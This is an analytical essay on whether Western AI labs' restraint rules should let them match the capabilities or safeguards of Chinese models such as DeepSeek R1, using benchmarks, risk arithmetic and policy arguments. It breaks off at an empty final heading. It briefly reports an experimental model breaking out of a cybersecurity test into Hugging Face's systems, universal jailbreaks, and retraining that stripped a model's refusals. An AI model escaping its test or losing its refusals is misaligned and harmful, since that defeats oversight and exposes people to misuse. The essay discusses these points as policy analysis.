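DeepSeek's lag was 7 to 10 months for the base model but much shorter for reasoning, since R1 appeared about six and a half weeks after the full o1 and four months after o1-preview. R1 beat o1-preview on AIME (79.8% against 56.7%) but trailed it on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 78.3%), so whether DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview in those four months depends on the test.

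Amodei ran one of DeepSeek's competitors and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so his estimate is worth checking. DeepSeek's own figures partly support him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on GPQA Diamond, by 65.0% to 59.1%, and on SWE-bench Verified, by 50.8% to 42.0%. But V3 was well ahead of Sonnet on AIME, MATH-500 and Codeforces. His estimate that V3 was close to models 7 to 10 months older is fair as an average, but V3's relative performance varied a lot by benchmark.

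A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong repost of the essay, raised another complaint, pointing out that the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the big labs had already known that reinforcement learning alone would work so well, or whether Amodei was playing it down.

This matters for restraint because DeepSeek published its training method along with the model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in a story reprinted by Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been influenced by R1. A matching rule with a ceiling based on scores doesn't account for this influence, so R1 may have made other developers more capable without raising the limit on what they could release.

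### What each rule would have allowed

A lab in Anthropic's position at the start of February 2025 has no reasoning model on the market, and its own Claude models don't count towards its ceiling. OpenAI had released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o3, on January 31. The o3-mini scores in the table are for its highest effort setting. The GPQA figure comes from *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the SWE-bench figure comes from The Decoder, a news site.

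| The lab may match | GPQA Diamond, leaving out R1 | GPQA Diamond, counting R1 | SWE-bench Verified, leaving out R1 | SWE-bench Verified, counting R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any released model | 79.7 (o3-mini) | 79.7 | 49.3 (o3-mini) | 49.3 |
| US labs' released models only | 79.7 (o3-mini) | does not apply | 49.3 (o3-mini) | does not apply |
| Open-weight models only | 59.1 (V3) | 71.5 (R1) | 42.0 (V3) | 49.2 (R1) |
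| Internal models too | 87.7 (o3) | 87.7 | 71.7 (o3) | 71.7 |

Letting a lab match any released model, rather than only American ones, made almost no difference in the eleven days between the releases of R1 and o3-mini, and none in February. R1 led o1 by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 0.9 on MATH-500 and 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. The AIME has 30 problems, so R1's lead there was less than a fifth of a problem, and it disappears if OpenAI's own figure for o1 is used. Under either rule, a lab had been free to release a reasoning model since December, when OpenAI released o1.

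SWE-bench also shows that such small gaps are weak evidence, because scores depend on the tools used to run the test. According to OpenAI (2025), o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with Agentless, a public set of tools, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. DeepSeek tested R1 with Agentless. If a rule specified the test but not the tools, a developer could argue for either of two scores 22 points apart.

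#### The leader's own ceiling

OpenAI is a special case because its models set everyone else's ceiling. On Epoch AI's index, a Google model released on January 21 scored 134, five points below R1. If no other American rival scored higher, counting DeepSeek would have raised OpenAI's ceiling from 134 to 139. But OpenAI was already selling o1, which scored 141, so even the higher ceiling would not have covered o1, let alone o3. On Chatbot Arena, Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 was level with R1, so counting DeepSeek would not have raised OpenAI's ceiling.

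More generally, a new rival that ranks second overall can raise the ceiling only for the leader, which is the lab that least needs a reason to release a model as good as the newcomer's.

#### Open weights

R1 mattered most under the rule that counts only open-weight models. Compared with V3, it raised the ceiling by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 7 on SWE-bench Verified, and doubled it on AIME, from 39.2% to 79.8%. Alibaba's QwQ, an earlier open-weight reasoning model, may have beaten V3 on some of these tests, which would make R1's contribution smaller, but QwQ was also Chinese. Without any Chinese models, the ceiling would have been around the level of Llama 3.1 405B, which was at or below V3's.

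The rule could apply to two sorts of release. Meta might have promised to publish weights only for models no stronger than those people could already download. R1 would then have allowed it to publish the weights of a reasoning model on a par with o1, which no American company had done. A lab that sells access through its own servers might instead have decided to match only capabilities that nobody can withdraw. It would have treated o1 as a model OpenAI could still withdraw, and R1 as the first strong reasoning model to be permanently available.

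Amodei gave less importance to whether a model's weights are available. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he called the question "mostly a red herring" and said that a model's strength accounts for 80 to 90% of how much it matters as competition. He was talking mainly about business, where customers can rent a model from a server whether or not its weights are available. A lab worried about misuse has more reason to care whether they are.

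#### Internal models

If internal models count, o3 sets the limit and R1 is irrelevant. The lab could have released a model that scored 16 points higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond and 22 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. It would have known this only because OpenAI chose to announce o3. If OpenAI had not announced it, the lab would have thought the limit was o1, and R1 would have seemed to have caught up with the whole field.

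The distinction between internal and released models was already becoming less clear. On February 2, OpenAI gave its highest-paying subscribers deep research, a tool that used a version of o3 to search the web and write reports. Subscribers could use some of o3's abilities through the tool but could not use the model directly. A rule about released models would need to specify whether this counts as a release.

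#### Cheap models and weaker safeguards

R1 also briefly led among cheap models. DeepSeek charged less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1-mini, its cheaper reasoning model. o1-mini scored 63.6% on AIME, and R1 raised the highest score among cheap models by 16 points. It kept this lead until January 31, when OpenAI released o3-mini, which at its medium setting matched o1.

R1 could have made a difference to the separate question of safeguard matching. Guo and colleagues reported an average of 95.0% for R1 across six safety benchmarks, against 93.6% for o1. But R1's average depends on a filter in DeepSeek's own service that checks conversations for keywords and has V3 review the suspicious ones. Without the filter, the average falls to 85.9%, and R1's score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, falls from 89.3% to 35.0%. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

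A lab that matched the weakest safeguards among comparable models could therefore have used R1 as an excuse to loosen its own. The excuse would have been poor, because R1's low HarmBench score is weak evidence that the model had made help with serious crimes freely available. DeepSeek attributed the score largely to copyright requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a well-known song.

### What Western labs did next

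American companies released several strong models in the three months after R1. Most of the work on them had begun before R1 came out, so the timing is weak evidence that R1 caused the releases.

| Date in 2025 | Release | Evidence that it was under way before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Google, updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Came out the day after R1; an earlier version appeared in December |
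| January 31 | OpenAI, o3-mini | OpenAI announced it in December for the end of January |
| February 5 | Google, experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google had another experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1206, out in December |
| February 17 | xAI, Grok 3 | Elon Musk said in early January that the first stage of training was complete |
| February 24 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its training data ends in October 2024 |
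| March 25 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing clear in public |
| April 16 | OpenAI, o3 | OpenAI announced it in December for shortly after o3-mini |

The best evidence that R1 sped anything up is a January 27 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and promised much better models. He also wrote "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). He added that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to carry on with its research roadmap (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*).

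Altman did not specify which releases he meant. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, which came out four days later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) repeated a *Wired* report that OpenAI had moved the date forward because of R1. The technology site BGR had argued just before the release that it was on schedule. Willison's notes from the December event record that Altman planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January". Both accounts can be right if R1 moved the launch by a few days. It cannot have moved it by much, because the January 31 launch matched Altman's December plan.

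R1 more plausibly changed the terms on which OpenAI launched o3-mini. OpenAI let people without a subscription use the model, the first time it had offered them a reasoning model, and tripled the daily limit for some paying users. DeepSeek's free app had just reached the top of Apple's App Store, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to make o3-mini free, though it may have intended to do so all along.

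OpenAI did not bring forward the release of the full o3. Altman had said in December that it would follow shortly after o3-mini, and OpenAI's February paper on programming still called it "soon-to-be-released". OpenAI announced the release in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* in April, about eleven weeks after o3-mini. If R1 had freed OpenAI from a private promise to hold o3 back, the model would probably have appeared sooner.

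Anthropic is the more interesting case because it was the company that people believed had promised to match its rivals. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic's first reasoning model, released after OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. That order suggests Anthropic waited, but it was working on the method before R1 appeared. Amodei's January essay named Anthropic among the companies that had found that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance. Willison also noted that the model's training data ended in October, which suggests an early start too, though Anthropic could have added the reasoning stage later.

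The scores show more clearly how little R1 had to do with it. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed R1, o1, o3-mini and Grok 3 on AIME. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announcement said the company had focused less on mathematics and programming contests and more on the work that businesses do, where it claimed the best results to date. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against 49.3% for o3-mini and 49.2% for R1.

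A rule of matching released models, applied to that test, would have forbidden the release. Counting DeepSeek as a rival would not have helped, because R1 was no better at repairing software than the American models. R1 raised the ceiling slightly in mathematics, where Anthropic did not use the room, and not at all in software, where Anthropic went 21 points past it. (The gap shrinks to about 9 points if one uses o3-mini's result with OpenAI's internal tools.)

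On GPQA Diamond, Claude scored 84.8% using several parallel attempts, while an early version of Grok 3 scored 84.6% using a majority vote over 64 attempts. xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier. Before that release, Claude's score would have been five points above o3-mini's ceiling. Only the rule that counts internal models would have allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both tests, since o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on the other test.

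Anthropic did not defend the release by pointing to DeepSeek or to any matching rule. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called DeepSeek "a new competitor" and placed it with the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. He added that Anthropic had for over a year regarded it as probably the most capable lab in China. This is the closest he came at the time to saying whether a Chinese lab counts as a rival under such a rule. But he meant that DeepSeek could build strong models and might win customers, and a company can compete with another for customers without treating the other's releases as permission to match them.

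R1 had a more visible effect on attitudes to open weights. By February 1 Altman was saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published two open-weight reasoning models that August, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without R1, but a matching rule would have had to take DeepSeek into account for a release of this kind.

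## The view that any developer with an available model counts

On one view, it makes no difference that DeepSeek is Chinese. If people can get hold of R1, a Western lab may release something as good, just as it could if Google had made the model. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Restraint matters because of what it keeps out of the world.
- Once anyone can obtain a capability, other developers can't keep it out by holding back.
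- So a lab achieves nothing by holding back a model no stronger than an available one, wherever the available one came from.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar argument about American restrictions on powerful AI. He argues that once models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

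Restraint can still be useful before a Chinese release, because a lab that holds a model back can give cyber defenders time. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a warning from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute thinks defenders have "a short window to prepare" before people can get today's best hacking capabilities without the same safeguards. On this view, the extra time from holding a model back runs out when a comparable model becomes available.

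Models differ in how available they are. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. On this view, a model with published weights counts permanently, while a hosted model counts only as long as the company keeps it running. A model that never leaves the lab doesn't count.

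### If a French lab had released R1

If Mistral, a French company, had published R1 in January 2025 with the same weights, scores and licence, an engineer in Ohio or a criminal could have downloaded it just as easily. A matching rule would also have set the same ceiling.

Anyone who would let an American lab match the French R1 but not the Chinese one therefore needs a reason other than availability. For example, the US government might find it easier to draw a French lab into an agreement to slow down, or might worry less about a French lab taking the lead. But these reasons concern what the lab or its government will do next, and R1 is equally available either way. People who find them persuasive think restraint has purposes beyond keeping capabilities out of the world, so they should reject the argument's first premise.

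Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes similarly neutral legal rules. Chinese and American models would face the same tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control, and companies could offer a model in the US only if it passed.

### OpenAI's comparison with Chinese models

The clearest case of a Western lab reasoning this way is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on August 5, 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk study OpenAI did before the release. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, and how much that would add to what people could already get.

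They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain a model but not build a similar one from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material from experts, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

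For comparison, they tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also used a research tool from the American company Perplexity, which appeared to run on R1. The only closed model they used for comparison was OpenAI's own o3.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on one and lost on the rest. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On long questions about creating biological threats, its differences from all three Chinese models were within the noise. The retrained model clearly beat all three only on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. When gpt-oss had neither the retraining nor a browser, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

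Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance the frontier. The cybersecurity half of the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, which did better, so it doesn't show what gpt-oss added beyond the Chinese models.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger than R1-0528, averaging about 3 to 5 points higher on its automated tests. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. These two Chinese releases made gpt-oss look like less of an advance, though it was no weaker than before. If OpenAI had excluded Chinese models, it would have had no open-weight baselines.

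The comparison was uneven, but a more even one would probably strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI retrained only its own model and gave the three Chinese models no browser, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to being dangerous in absolute terms. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not share them.

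OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss fell below its "High" level in biology and cybersecurity, so the release did not depend on the Chinese models alone. The case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released a model above that level because Moonshot already had. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical risk even if no single release was a clear jump.

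### Whether attackers would use the Chinese model anyway

The argument from availability depends on the assumption that an attacker who can't get the new model will use the old one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for GovAI. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Meta's framework was worded especially strongly, so that a model would meet the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Under a literal reading, an equally capable Qwen model could keep any Meta model below the threshold.

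The brief argues that safeguard matching, in which a company lowers its protections to a competitor's level, leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. It rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold.

Attackers today probably know about Chinese models. DeepSeek's app topped the App Store in January 2025, and Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. But someone can know that a Chinese model such as Kimi exists without knowing that it would help with a weapon. Williams and colleagues worry about the attacker who keeps using a better-known model and succeeds because its maker has loosened the protections.

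Language is a small obstacle to switching, since R1 and its successors work in English. Hardware is a bigger one. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, though users can also rent the models from hosting companies. Skilled users can switch. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

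These doubts about knowledge and switching mostly count against safeguard matching. If an American lab releases a model as strong as Kimi K2 and keeps filters on it, an attacker who has never heard of Kimi gets little more help than before, provided the filters work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that tests by Far.ai, a nonprofit, turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two American models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's protections on many kinds of request.

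A lab that responds to a Chinese open-weight model by publishing its own weights, as OpenAI did, can't make users keep any filters. Even if the lab intends to match only the Chinese model's capability, releasing the weights also lowers its safeguards to that model's level.

Attackers could use two models together, which weakens the case for both kinds of matching. An attacker might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to a well-guarded American model and the openly harmful parts to an unguarded Chinese one. Even models with the same overall score have different strengths, so a new model can make new combinations possible even with its filters on.

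Two models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in the ability that matters. British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. If a US lab published the weights of one of those models because K3 was just as good at mathematics, it would give people a hacking ability they could not get from K3. A matching rule meant to prevent misuse therefore has to compare models on the dangerous ability.

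The same test illustrates why defenders of the argument take even weaker Chinese models seriously. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For tasks K3 can do, an attacker may get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

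### Accidents and loss of control

The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker needs only one good model. It is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the harm is no smaller because a Chinese chatbot might have given the same advice to someone else. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of people exposed to risky models.

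This counts heavily against safeguard matching, but less clearly against capability matching, because a better-protected model may draw people away from a worse one. In an invented example, a Chinese model has 10 million users and causes 2 serious accidents per million, or 20 in all. An American lab releases an equally capable model that causes 1 per million. Six million people switch to it and 4 million new users join them. The total is now:

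(4 × 2) + (10 × 1) = 18

The American release has prevented two accidents. If the American lab drops its safeguards to the Chinese level, both models cause 2 accidents per million and the total is 28. If few users switched and many were new, even the careful release would raise the total.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own against its developers' wishes, is harder to fit into the argument at all. A model doesn't have to be available to anyone outside the lab to escape from it, and each one is a separate source of danger. If each model has an independent probability p of causing such an event, the chance that at least one of n models does so is:

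1 − (1 − p)^n

Williams and colleagues use a probability of 1% per model, so a second model nearly doubles the risk. Filters on users' requests do little to reduce that risk, so the objection also applies to capability matching. It applies even to developing a matching model without releasing it.

Defenders can reply that risks don't always add up like this. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that attacks the idea of excusing a risk because others are already taking it, gave a counterexample. In it, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first developer to build one determines whether everyone survives.

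| Developers | Chance of disaster at an independent 1% each | Chance of disaster in the commenter's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 89.3% |

In the commenter's example, the third developer adds less than 3 points. The example rightly corrects the arithmetic, but it is a poor reason to go ahead, because the added risk is small only when disaster is already nearly certain. The post's footnote gives a better reply. Developers use similar technology, so if the technology is unsafe, their models may all fail together, and a second model built like the first would then add little risk. Nobody knows how closely the failures of American and Chinese models would coincide.

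Another reply is that open-weight models can make loss of control less likely. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that this holds for models at the capability level it discusses, because outside researchers can retrain them and study their internals, and because the public learns what AI can do. But if a Chinese open-weight model already provides those benefits, an equally capable American one adds little. So a lab that discounts the risks of its release because Kimi exists should discount the benefits too.

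### The least careful developer sets the baseline

Williams and colleagues also object that comparing oneself with competitors lets the least responsible developer set the standard for the industry. For safeguards, this follows from the arithmetic. If P is the protection that a rule requires, and p(d) is the protection on developer d's comparable model, safeguard matching sets:

P(R) = the lowest p(d) among the developers in the rival set R

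Adding a developer can only lower P or leave it unchanged. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how low P can go. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", but users can remove the model's protections anyway.

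Chinese labs aren't the only ones that can lower the standard this way. When OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss, the model's refusals fell almost to zero, so an American release could already have done the same in August 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice across both developers and countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Excluding Chinese labs from the rival set would not solve the problem while any careless or open-weight developer remained in it.

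Capability matching has a milder version of the problem. The least restrained developer sets the limit, but a lab that strictly matches never raises it. A rule that allows a small margin does let labs raise the limit. Suppose a lab in California and a lab in Hangzhou may each release models up to 2 points better than the other's best. If both start at 100 and take turns using the full margin, the tenth release reaches 120, and both labs can truthfully describe each release as a small step.

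*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* discusses the same danger in safety policies. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or with the riskiest models already available. Under the second comparison, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns of "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), but adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Defenders of the view can accept a fixed limit on total risk as well and keep most of their argument. An available Chinese model would then remove one reason for holding back, but it would not be enough to justify a release.

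Critics also ask why AI companies should have an excuse that other industries don't. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. The comparison is fair for accidents, since each airline's crashes add to the total, but it is weaker for misuse, since the same attacker may use either model.

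The asbestos example is more awkward for defenders. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. In the defenders' favor, the brief notes that people sometimes accept comparative reasoning in virus research, where one more lab working with the same virus may add relatively little risk. However, those labs are strictly regulated, and AI companies mostly are not.

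### What is particular to Chinese models

A rule based on availability ignores nationality, but in practice it often applies to Chinese labs because they publish the weights of very strong models. Webster observes that US companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China apparently shares its best. The Chinese government has the power to stop these releases, and companies could stop them for business reasons, but models already published would still count.

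Trust is the difference that is hardest to fit into the argument. Some Western firms won't use a Chinese model, perhaps because they fear for their data or their reputation. For them, R1 was available only in theory, and an equally strong American model would bring the capability into hospitals or banks that had gone without it. The benefit to these firms is a reason to release the American model, but more accidents should be expected because more people would be exposed. Attackers are less likely to be put off by a model's reputation.

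OpenAI has an interest in both sides of this question. In October 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told businesses to consider the "safety and security elements" of Chinese models and to prefer Western ones for cybersecurity, according to Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026). The more persuasive that advice is, the harder it is for OpenAI to argue that its own model adds nothing to what customers already have. An unnamed Chinese expert told the Chinese state newspaper that a model's security depends on how people deploy it and who has access, and that the developers' location can't settle the matter.

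Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is who owns and operates the server, so an American company that runs Kimi on its own machines need not send its data to China. This addresses the worry about data but not the possibility of hidden flaws in the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that many users adopted R1 and V3 anyway because the models were free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. As more firms do the same, Chinese releases come closer to being available to everyone, as the argument assumes.

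## The view that competition with China permits matching, and more

The argument from availability would apply equally if Mistral, rather than DeepSeek, had made R1, but the difference matters a great deal to people who think mainly about national power. They hold that the country with the best AI may come to dominate the others, that this country must not be China, and that it is therefore too dangerous for Western labs to hold back.

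In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, which several American companies would certainly have. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar. China might then pull ahead even with equally good AI, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and they might keep their lead by using AI to build better AI. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

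Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops the idea into two scenarios. In the one Anthropic hopes for, the US has tightened chip controls and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that appears in the US in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months because Chinese labs still use American chips and copy American models. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap systems abroad.

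American officials were blunter in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead of the US in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Days later, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the US was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

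Together these statements suggest an argument in four steps, though not everyone quoted here accepts all of them:

- Advanced AI will give decisive power to the country that leads in it.
- Chinese labs answer to an authoritarian state, which would misuse that power.
- Chinese labs will reach any given level whatever Western labs do.
- So a Western lab that holds back shifts power to China without reducing the risk from AI.

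### Whether the best AI confers decisive power

Hacking is the best example for people who think competition with China permits matching, and more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks on its own. If a Chinese lab had built such a model even a few months before anyone in the United States, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure while the country had no comparable tool for defence.

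A lead of a given length may also come to matter more. Suppose China trails by six months, and AI then doubles the speed of AI research in both countries. After six months at the faster pace, a six-month lag will represent as much progress as a year did before.

But the country with the best models may not be the one that gains most from them. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) warned in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the US could sprint ahead on models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to adopt them. He noted that in 2024 China added over ten times as much net generating capacity as the US, and that its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's. If power depends mostly on adoption, generating capacity and industry, a lab could hold back a model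 for a few months without doing its country much harm.

Anthropic answers that model quality matters most because it drives adoption and sales. That seems right for capabilities that a government can use immediately, such as hacking. The claim that a lead would last is much more speculative. Amodei himself thought it unclear whether a world with one AI power would stay that way, and Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

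### Whether a Chinese lab's model is the state's

Amodei did not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary. He thought its staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers", but they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". In this argument, that tie to the government separates DeepSeek from Mistral. The same reasoning would apply to a lab in any other authoritarian state, but Anthropic thinks China is the only country besides the US with well-funded and highly talented labs chasing the frontier.

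Anthropic gives two main reasons for worry. Dictators have always needed many people for surveillance and repression, and AI could do much of that work. China's security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang. China's armed forces also buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

R1 is an awkward example, though, because anyone could download its weights, including both the Chinese army and the Pentagon. A published model gives its maker's government no exclusive advantage. The premise has more force for a model that a lab keeps private, or shows to officials months before publishing it. The Chinese government can stop an open release, so it could keep a model private whenever the model seemed valuable enough.

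Another objection is that even if Chinese dominance would be bad, dominance by the US government and a few American companies wouldn't necessarily be good. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* prefers an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one if forced to choose, but adds that "those aren't really the only choices available to us".

Amodei's essay contains a partial reply. He wanted to deny authoritarian governments military dominance, but thought everyone should still share in the medical and economic benefits. Anthropic adds that elected governments should be the ones to shape the rules. Both replies assume that American institutions can control the companies and restrain their own use of AI. People may doubt this without thinking any better of the Chinese government.

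### Whether Chinese labs will get there anyway

The third step is the weakest, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Anthropic. The company credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, but thinks they have stayed close to American labs by getting American chips and distilling American models. If so, how soon they reach a given level depends partly on what Americans do, and selling a stronger model in the US gives them a better one to copy.

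*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), a set of written answers to a House committee, makes a similar case about chips. Clark notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, admitted the company worked at a fourfold disadvantage in computing. He also cites reports that DeepSeek delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese maker. Clark was arguing for stricter controls, and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, but Liang had little reason to exaggerate his own company's weakness.

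Defenders can answer that a delay would not stop China from catching up eventually. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. But in the same interview he said that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Catching up in 2038 would be too late to cause the shift in power that worries him. The argument works only if Chinese labs would arrive within a few years regardless, which its best-informed supporters deny.

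A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. If Anthropic alone holds back, it may hardly delay Chinese labs, because they can still copy OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI and Google would also still be releasing strong models, so the US would keep most or all of its lead without Anthropic's help.

### What one lab's restraint costs its country

A country's position at the frontier depends on its best lab. When the two US labs have released models at 100 and 95 and the Chinese lab is at 85, the American lead is 15 points. The lead would have been 10 if the top lab had held its model back, but still 15 if only the second lab had. National power is therefore a possible reason for the leading lab not to hold back, but almost no reason for the others.

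Even the leader can help its country without a public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and reported that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. A government can likewise use a model that the public cannot. A lab that stays out of the market mainly loses revenue and foreign customers. Both matter to national power, since revenue pays for chips and foreign customers may turn to Chinese models, but losing a few months of sales is a much smaller loss than the one Bessent described.

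The claim that restraint doesn't reduce risk is also too strong. An American model that escapes its developers' control is dangerous whatever China has built. Amodei accepts this, and on his account restraint does work, but a country needs a lead before it can hold back. He told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months making sure its own models were safe. But he thought it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options, because the US would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese models and Chinese domination.

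### A minimum where the rule had a maximum

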